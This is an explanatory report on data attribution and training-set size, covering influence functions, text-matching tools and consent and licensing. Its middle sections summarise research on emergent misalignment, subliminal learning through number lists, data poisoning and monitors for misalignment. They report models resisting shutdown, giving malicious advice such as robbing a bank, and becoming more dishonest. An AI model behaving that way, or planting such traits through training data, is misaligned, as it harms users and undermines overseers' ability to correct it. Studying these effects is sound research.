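The exact way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, illustrate this with four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and stand 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm high. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair will be about 95 cm high. Without the lightest chair, the line predicts 100 cm, so that chair's influence on the prediction is about 5 cm. With a neural network, researchers usually start both training runs from the same random parameters and compare the loss on the output being traced.

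Leave-one-out retraining takes one extra training run per example. If a small classifier trains in ten seconds, the runs for 1,000 examples take less than three hours, and researchers can use the retrained models to study any number of outputs.

Training a model with a billion parameters once on a billion documents of the average length in C4 takes about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. A billion such runs take 2.5 × 10^30, more than four million times the computation DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The total grows with the square of the number of documents, because a larger set requires more runs and makes each run longer.

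Leave-one-out retraining can also be misleading. K and Søgaard describe two similar examples that together determine where a classifier draws its boundary. Removing either one changes almost nothing, so each seems to have no influence, but removing both moves the boundary completely. Leave-one-out retraining could miss the influence of two copies of a false news story in the same way. Testing every pair among 1,000 examples would take 499,500 runs, and testing every possible group is infeasible even for a set that small.

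### The influence-function shortcut

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on that example. At the lowest point, the slope is zero in every direction:

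∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

The gradient, ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Changing ε moves the lowest point, and differentiating the equation at ε = 0 shows how fast:

H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Removing an example amounts to changing its weight by −1/N, so the effect on the loss for a test case is

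change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last factor, the gradient of the training loss, measures how strongly the example's loss responds to a change in each parameter. This gradient is small for an example that the model already fits well. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters move little because moving them would raise the loss on other examples. Where the loss is nearly flat, even a small gradient moves them far. The gradient of the test loss then converts the parameter change into an effect on the output under investigation. Researchers can combine the test gradient with the inverse Hessian once, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

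The shortcut assumes that removing one example is a small change, which is false for the four chairs. It estimates the lightest chair's influence on the predicted height at 0.07 cm, when the true figure is 4.8 cm. That chair is so far from the others that it has already pulled the line to within half a centimetre of it, so its remaining pull is weak. With thousands of chairs of all sizes, the estimate would be nearly exact. The shortcut can therefore fail on a very small data set, though retraining then takes so little compute that nobody needs the shortcut.

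### Why the shortcut fails for deep networks

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that neural networks break this assumption in two ways. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, which leaves the loss flat in some directions and the Hessian without an inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. A further problem is that the Hessian of a network with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries, too many to store.

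*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that estimates of a training example's influence were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Adding parameters and layers can therefore make attribution unreliable even when the training set stays the same.

Later methods replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. This makes the calculation possible, but the result now approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example better or worse, while penalising changes to its parameters and its other outputs. That may differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

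A method called EK-FAC makes the matrix small enough to use. It treats each layer separately and describes it with one matrix for its inputs, one for the gradients at its outputs, and a list of corrections. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full matrix has 16 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers.

### Influence estimates for large language models

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four of Anthropic's research models, with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one case they studied an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. The training passages that ranked highest for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. That passage shared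 little wording with the refusal but had a similar theme.

Even with EK-FAC, searching the whole training set to trace a single output takes about as much computation as training the model did, because it requires a gradient for every passage. Grosse and colleagues spread this computation over many outputs by studying them together. In most of their experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages, only a fraction of the total, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some more influential ones.

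They also checked their estimates against the adjusted-model calculation rather than actual retraining. The Hal passage is therefore a plausible influence on the answer, but nobody has shown that the model would have answered differently without it.

### Working backwards through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating it at the end of training. Each training step computes new parameters from the old ones and a batch of examples. The method starts with the loss on one output and works backwards through every step, using the chain rule to add up how much each example's weight contributed to that loss.

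To test the method, the researchers removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained the model and compared its actual loss with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order. The correlation was 0.96 for a small image network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image network and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

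This is a great improvement, but it has limits. Ilyas and Engstrom traced only Gemma's fine-tuning, not its original training on general text. The method also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which may require changing the usual procedure. Finally, 1% of the image set is 500 pictures, so the test confirms predictions for groups more directly than it confirms any one picture's score.

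Tracing each output also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That is about 15 minutes on one processor for the image network, but for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, tracing a single answer would take several times the computation of the original training.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted mixture of outputs, so they choose a few mixtures and estimate the individual influences from those. They tested this on 500 outputs from an image network trained on 50,000 pictures, and 500 from a language model with 92 million parameters fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. The table gives the correlation between their estimates and the results of actual retraining after removing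 1% of the data.

| Backward passes for 500 outputs | Image network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact method) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of passes to a fifth reduces the agreement by about half. Accurate attribution is possible for small models and for fine-tuning, but these methods still require far too much computation for routine use on a leading language model's full training set.

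### Matching text instead of finding causes

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that their search tool checks an answer against a model's entire training set of 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in an average of about 4.5 seconds.

The tool is fast because it searches an index built in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, ordered by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary orders its entries. Finding a phrase by repeatedly halving such a list takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions, and doubling the text adds one more step. The tool finds the longest match starting at each point in the answer and keeps the longest and most unusual matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation.

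When a model answered that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the training data and linked to the original web page. A user can check the claim there, but the model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages with different wording. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the retrieved documents as having caused the answer.

Text matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. In longer snippets, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. The Hal passage would also be hard to find by text matching, because it resembles the refusal in theme rather than wording.

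Causal claims need a different test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained a model from scratch without the passages that several methods ranked highest. This is the right kind of evidence, but retraining takes a lot of compute, and the researchers did it for only four outputs.

### Why the order of the examples matters

An example's influence also depends on when it is used in training. The toy spam filter from the start of this report shows this with three e-mails. Suppose someone wants to know whether e-mail B, the genuine message about an invoice and a meeting, affects how the filter treats a new message whose only listed word is "invoice".

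| Order of training | Verdict with B | Verdict without B | Influence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Inbox | Spam | Decisive |
| B, C, A | Spam | Spam | None |

In the first order, B arrives after the filter has learned to treat "invoice" as a sign of spam, and training on B corrects that. In the second, B arrives while all the parameters are still zero, so the filter classifies it correctly and learns nothing from it. Someone could read all three e-mails and all three parameters and still not know whether B affected the filter.

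How much an example changes a network depends on the network's state when the example arrives, and that state depends on everything that came before. This supports Søgaard's point that even a model with two parameters can be training-opaque.

K and Søgaard measured the problem in small image networks. Some learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 1,000 examples, and others learned to tell the letter A from B using about 800. The researchers calculated every example's leave-one-out influence, then changed only the order of training and calculated it again. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.112 for the digits and 0.004 for the letters. About 17% of the top tenth of digit examples in one run were also in the top tenth in another. For the letters the overlap was about 10%, the same as chance alone would give.

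These networks were at least 95% accurate, so removing one example may have had a smaller effect than random variation. The result does not prove that influence is always this unstable. Some ways of scoring influence that need less computation gave much more consistent results, but the most consistent ones did worst at finding harmful examples that the researchers had planted. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) found that an example's influence on the model's loss for that same example is considerably more stable. Measuring this can help developers find mislabelled data, but it does not explain a decision about somebody new.

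One response is to average over many training runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that an average can hide differences between training examples. Removing one example might always raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but a developer who retrains only once will probably see a benefit only from removing the first. They instead call an example influential if the effect of removing it stands out from the random variation between runs. They used this approach to find planted examples that had changed the opinions in the output of a language model with 8 billion parameters.

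Averages also describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but a rejected loan applicant wants to know about the particular model used to reject her. Ilyas and Engstrom answer her question by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. A bank that wants to use their method therefore has to keep both the training data and a record of how it trained the model.

### What a smaller training set changes

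A smaller set makes these problems easier to study but does not remove them. With 1,000 examples and ten seconds per run, a developer could repeat the whole leave-one-out analysis for 100 different orders in about 12 days on one machine. Nobody could do this for a billion documents. The results would show which examples matter consistently and which matter only in some orders. But if they vary as much as K and Søgaard's did, they would also show that the data alone do not determine which examples mattered.

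Changing the training method can make a training example's influence traceable without shrinking the data. A Naive Bayes spam filter, for example, relies on word counts, which are the same whatever order the messages are processed in. If "invoice" appears in 300,000 of a million spam messages, removing one that contains it leaves 299,999 out of 999,999. Anyone can calculate that message's influence exactly, without retraining, and it would be just as easy with a billion messages. A large training set therefore makes influence untraceable only if the result also depends on the order of training.

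The size of the model matters too. Søgaard estimates that summarising the training history of a network with n parameters and m batches of data involves at least m × n² interactions. By that estimate, doubling the number of parameters quadruples the minimum number of interactions, while doubling the data only doubles it.

### The share of one document

As a training set grows, the influence of a typical document shrinks, both because the influence formula includes a factor of 1/N and because many documents repeat the same information. If a fact appears in 10,000 documents, the model's knowledge of it does not depend on any one of them.

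Grosse and colleagues' estimates are consistent with this. On their scale, a passage with an influence of 0.1 makes the model's response about 10% more likely, and an influence of 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. Passages above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight responses they plotted had a passage above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these responses from many examples together.

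But the influence was spread very unevenly. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the response. That narrows the search, but in a scan of five million passages, the top 1% is still 50,000 passages, which would take nearly eight months to read full-time.

A document's share can also be estimated from how much a model can memorize. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, each equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question. The next table divides this capacity equally among documents of 1,000 tokens. Each document contains about 2,800 bits that a good language model could not have predicted.

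| Training tokens | Capacity per document | Share of the document it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 133 million | 217,000 bits | All |
| 10 billion | 2,880 bits | All |
| 1 trillion | 29 bits | 1% |
| 15 trillion | 1.9 bits | 0.07% |

With 15 trillion tokens, the model can store about two bits per document, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions. Other estimates of capacity per parameter are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, and Song and Ye measured about 0.8 in their own small transformers. At 0.8, the model can store less than half a bit per document.

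These are averages, and a model memorises some texts more than others. It may store a frequently repeated text word for word and retain nothing specific from most others. Souly and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with 250 poisoned documents, a tiny fraction of its training data. The figures also leave out what a document contributes to general patterns, such as grammar or the usual form of a contract, because Morris and colleagues count only information specific to the training set. A document may therefore influence a model without leaving anything in it that anyone could trace back to that document.

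As each document's share of the training set shrinks, it becomes harder for outsiders to tell whether the document was included. Morris and colleagues tested a common method, which infers that a model was trained on a text if its loss on that text is unusually low. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, the method scored 96 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 55 when the same kind of model was trained on nine times as much text. They predict that, for most current language models, the method would do no better than random guessing on the average document. An author who suspects that a developer used her book, but can't search the training set, is therefore more likely to find evidence if the model was trained on little text.

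## Small training sets with effects their readers did not foresee

Since 2025, researchers have fine-tuned language models on sets of between 50 and about 10,000 examples, and the models often behaved in ways that nothing in the examples suggested. A small training set is still easier to search, and its influence on a model is easier to trace. But critics of large sets usually also expect that people who have read every example will know how the model will behave, and these experiments are evidence against that.

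### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational.

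Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

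If the examples average 200 words, one person could read 6,000 of them in two working weeks. A programmer who did so would have noticed the security flaws and expected the model to write insecure code, but would have had no reason to expect it to give advice on robbing banks. The programmer might still have rejected the set, which is an advantage of being able to read it. But most readers who are not doctors would miss subtly wrong medical advice, which caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Misalignment appeared when only a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, although for code it took three quarters.

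Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice worked nearly as well. These results were as hard to foresee as the misalignment itself.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment also depends on details that a reader would probably ignore. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that the results were highly sensitive to the length of the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice. Changing the form while keeping the content the same reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. Even a reader who knew about emergent misalignment could not have predicted a set's effects from its content alone.

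### Opinions, music and old bird names

Other researchers chose examples that a reader would have little reason to reject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions. One version of the set had sober, factually defensible answers that leaned right, and another had answers that leaned left. The researchers reviewed the answers themselves, and both sets passed OpenAI's moderation check. Each set moved the model's answers in its own political direction on most of the other subjects tested, such as criminal justice.

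They also asked leading questions designed to draw out extreme views. An AI model scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Fine-tuning set | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

A careful reader might have guessed the direction of the general shift. Without fine-tuning, the original model's answers shifted the same way, but less, when its prompt included five of the examples. More strangely, the table shows that the right-leaning set also nearly tripled the score on hard-left questions. Some of the change may therefore be a greater tendency to agree with leading questions rather than a new ideology.

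The effect of a training set about music was harder for a reader to foresee. Training on 100 friendly answers that favoured country music, and did not mention parties, politicians or policies, raised the score on hard-right questions to 0.65.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 American names from 1838 that have since fallen out of use. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, repeated this with two small open models, adding the user name Michael to every request. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received current bird names, the share rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other for Michael, but stayed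 low for other users.

The added examples were accurate and harmless, but they supplied a contrast. Before they were added, every request came from Michael, so nothing in the data linked the old names to him in particular. The effect came from combining the two batches, so a reader who approved each one separately would have missed it. The larger set had the stronger effect, so the experiment does not support the idea that more data dilutes a problem.

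### Testing the readers

Most of these studies did not test what readers would have expected, but Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) did in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They collected thousands of sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples. Each set made a model more likely to show at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one case, everyday questions and answers led a model to respond to criticism with repetitive apologies. For 64 of these sets, 21 machine-learning researchers guessed which behaviour would result.

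The researchers named a behaviour that the set did produce in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets produced several of the eight behaviours. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 86%. If only the behaviour that each set was meant to produce counts as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57% and random guessing 12.5%. Most of the model's other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the sets produced.

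Readers who spent more time might do better. The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set, and in 65% of trials they looked at no more than the ten examples on display. Ye and colleagues had also searched for sets whose effects were hard to predict, so the effects of an ordinary set might be more predictable. Still, the problem has occurred in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

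### Number sequences that pass on a preference

Patience would not have helped with subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In their main experiment, one model passes a preference to another through lists of numbers. The original study used some OpenAI models that researchers can no longer fine-tune, but van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open ones:

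1. They gave a "teacher" model a prompt telling it that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that was not simply a list of numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, and compared it with a student trained on lists from a teacher without the special prompt.

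The students of Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, generally named the teacher's animal more often than the comparison students did. The effect was even larger for politicians. The comparison student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher had a prompt about Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was not consistent, since Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers, and Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect.

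A careful reader of the training set would have seen only numbers. A classifier trained to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones barely beat guessing, scoring 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so it cannot come merely from how often each number appears.

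Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way through ordinary text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had misaligned teacher models answer harmless questions, then used an AI model to filter out any answers that looked misaligned. Student models trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned answers to 57.6% of test questions, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

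Subliminal learning has narrow limits, though. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The student based on Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the student based on a different model, Llama, named them in only a few percent. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of additional ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and usually weakened or disappeared when the standing instruction in the test differed from the one in training.

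A one-line record of which model wrote the numbers and under what instructions would have warned someone about these sets. Such a record is more useful here than reading all 10,000 examples.

### The objection from pretraining

All the language models described so far had learned from a vast corpus before fine-tuning. Six thousand pieces of insecure code contain no instructions for robbing a bank, so the model must have learned about bank robbery elsewhere. A critic of large training sets can therefore argue that the small set only brought out what the model had learned from the large one, and that a model trained only on a small, readable set would not have behaved so unexpectedly.

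Studies of the models' internal features largely support the first part of this argument. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity while it processed some of its pretraining data, then looked for features that became stronger after fine-tuning on wrong answers. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

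Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a group of directions in the activity of a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also kept the model from learning the narrow task it was being fine-tuned on, so it may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment. The model had already received some assistant training, so the directions may not have come from pretraining.

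*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the source of persona features linked to misalignment. The features responded most strongly to texts about villains, domination and manipulation. The models' real training data are secret, so this resemblance doesn't show that such texts caused the features. Fine-tuning models on lightly tidied human texts of this kind produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers and often made the models incoherent. When an AI model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, the figure reached 10.4% and the answers stayed coherent. Both sets contained sinister subject matter, so a reader checking only for that could not have told them apart.

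The objection is right about where the content of the surprising answers comes from, and publishing only the fine-tuning set leaves that source hidden. But the objection does little to help someone who wants a capable chatbot from a small set, because nobody has trained one from scratch on a set that one person could read. In practice, the small curated set is usually a fine-tuning set, and these surprises occur with fine-tuning sets.

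### Models trained from scratch

The second part of the objection is that small sets alone hold no surprises. Testing this requires models that were not also trained on a vast corpus. Askin and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on artificial sequences that mean nothing in any human language. Each task had two consistent ways of answering. They trained the model to use the first way everywhere, then fine-tuned it to use the second for one task in one "domain", the artificial counterpart of a subject such as medicine.

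The second way of answering spread to the same task in other domains. For the easiest task, its rate there rose by 15 to 18 percentage points whatever the mix of answers in pretraining. For the hardest, the increase was larger when more of the pretraining data used the second way, going from about 7 points at a 32.5% share to 15 points at 100%. A narrow change can spread without any web text, although earlier training can affect how far. Neither way of answering was harmful, so the experiment did not test for malice.

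Subliminal learning also occurs without pretraining on language. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) gave a teacher network and a student network the same random starting parameters. Each network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs. It then read real digits correctly 55% of the time, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

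Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain why the shared starting point matters. In the simplest case, the teacher takes one small training step, Δ, in the direction that most quickly reduces its errors on digits. Let J list how much each extra output changes, on a given noise image, when each parameter changes. The teacher's step shifts its extra outputs by about JΔ. To copy that shift, the student takes the step

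s = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the two steps is

Δ · s = η|JΔ|²

This is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, and if the overlap is positive, its step also reduces errors on digits. If the networks start from different parameters, J differs between them, so the result is not a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

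Real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the overlap was positive on 78% of them but tiny. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

These experiments show that a training set does not have to be vast to have surprising effects. But no one seems to have tested whether a language model trained only on real text, in a set small enough for people to read, would develop anything like a toxic persona. Such a model would have fewer characters to draw on, and the critics may well be right that its surprises would be milder.

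### Predicting the effects from inside the model

Internal features can sometimes reveal a change before ordinary tests do. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, GPT-4o scored zero on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test, but the toxic-persona feature was already noticeably more active. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven directions in four open models during fine-tuning. Across 468 checkpoints, their monitor missed 1.8% of the misaligned ones and raised a false alarm for 2.0% of the others. Both checks work without anyone reading the fine-tuning set, but they need access to the model's internal activity and to a version from before fine-tuning.

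For subliminal learning, researchers can even make a prediction from the teacher's prompt and the original model, without the lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how the prompt about an animal shifted the teacher's internal activity. They added the same shift to the original model and counted how often it then named the animal. Across 16 animals, this correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal.

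Predicting emergent misalignment before fine-tuning requires the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues ran the training examples and 822 test prompts through the original model and measured how far each prompt's internal activity lay from the average of the examples. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because it comes from averages over groups of prompts and from the layer that worked best. The method predicts which prompts will get misaligned answers, but not whether a new training set will cause misalignment at all.

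Their results also suggest that an explanation based on one training set may fail for another, even in the same model. The internal directions associated with bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

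A developer can also use these directions to screen examples before training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that compares the model's internal activity for each example with its activity for its own usual answer, measured along a direction that represents a trait. The method can flag examples that content filters miss. It requires both the example and the model, because the same text may shift one model towards a trait and leave another unchanged.

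## What smaller training sets would do for accountability, and what they would cost

A smaller training set helps with only some parts of accountability. It makes it easier to find out what a developer used, to ask people for permission, and to delete something afterwards. It does much less for someone who wants a decision explained, and it doesn't affect who must answer for the model. The loss of ability is small for many narrow tasks and very large for a general chatbot.

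### Knowing what a developer used

A developer that trains on 1,000 books can publish their titles, and any author can check the list in a minute, but a developer that trains on the web often could not write such a list. In June 2026, Californian legislators were considering AB 412, a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. Joe Mullin objected in Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) that the necessary information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. This objection has little force against a set of 1,000 books, so the size of the training set affects whether a legislature can reasonably demand a list of works or has to settle for a summary.

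But a developer can publish even a very large training set. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the training data, code and parameters of its Olmo models. According to the institute's description, reproduced in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the main data for OLMo 2 came from three existing collections and covers seven domains, including web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedias. The web pages are the top 10% of a larger collection, as ranked by a quality classifier. Models of different sizes trained on between 4 and 6 trillion tokens of this mixture. Anyone can search this text and find out where it came from.

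Switzerland has a similar model, Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They released the parameters, the data and the training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). This is unusual even among "open" models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Most are only open-weight, which means that anyone can download the parameters.

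Opening the data seems to reduce a model's ability only slightly. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored a few points below the best open-weight models on multiple-choice tests and did better overall than the larger Apertus model. The leading models have improved a great deal since then.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also suggests that companies largely choose how transparent to be. It rates 13 companies on 100 indicators, with scores from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The five companies with open-weight models did better on average than the eight without, but while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the overall mean of 41. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as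 the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models, such as data and computing. Business customers may be better able than the public to demand this information.

The Index cannot show whether companies with smaller training sets disclose more, because the size of the training data is itself one of the indicators, and companies tend to score poorly on the group of indicators it belongs to.

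### Consent and licensing

Asking permission takes longer when there are more people to ask. If a clerk spent one minute on each of C4's 365 million documents, the job would take about 3,000 working years. Contacting the writers of 1,000 books, at an hour each, would take about six months.

A small group of contributors can also have a continuing say in how their data is used, which is a better form of consent than a single signature. Nobody could refuse a new use on behalf of all the people who wrote 365 million web pages. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that Gebru praised, gathered about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in a ten-day campaign. According to Mozilla, the licence for Te Hiku's speech models keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A company that wants to use the recordings for something new therefore has somebody to ask, and that person can refuse.

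Developers can get permission in bulk, for example by licensing a newspaper's whole archive with one contract. The public knows little about such contracts, including what the individual writers receive. EU copyright law lets developers copy publicly accessible works unless the owner has opted out in a form that software can read, and a program can check a billion pages for opt-outs. The Apertus team applied opt-outs even to pages collected before the owners had made them. According to Hugging Face, users of The Stack, a large collection of computer code, must keep their copies up to date so that later opt-outs take effect. An opt-out is weaker than consent, because many people never learn that they could have objected.

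A large collection can also consist entirely of text that anyone may reuse. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on one and two trillion tokens from it, and these performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which came out in 2023. Using only licensed text therefore set the models back a couple of years, far less than using only 1,000 books would have. However, many of the writers chose an open licence before they had heard of language models, so the licence doesn't quite amount to consent to training.

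A small training set can still contain works used without permission. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covers roughly half a million books, at about $3,000 each. If the books average 100,000 words, they contain about 67 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 15-trillion-token training set. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a library was not. Anthropic's liability arose from how it had acquired the books, so a developer with only 1,000 pirated books would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

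### Explaining and correcting a decision

COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that a small training set does not guarantee accountability. The score draws on a criminal record and a 137-item questionnaire, and its developer fitted it to a data set that was tiny by the standards of the web. But the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so neither judges nor defendants can see how it calculates the score. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin still allowed judges to consider the score, with written warnings.

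In 2017, the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the consequences for Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. A New York parole board denied him parole, partly because of a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but he could not show how much it had raised his score because he did not know how much weight the formula gave to that answer.

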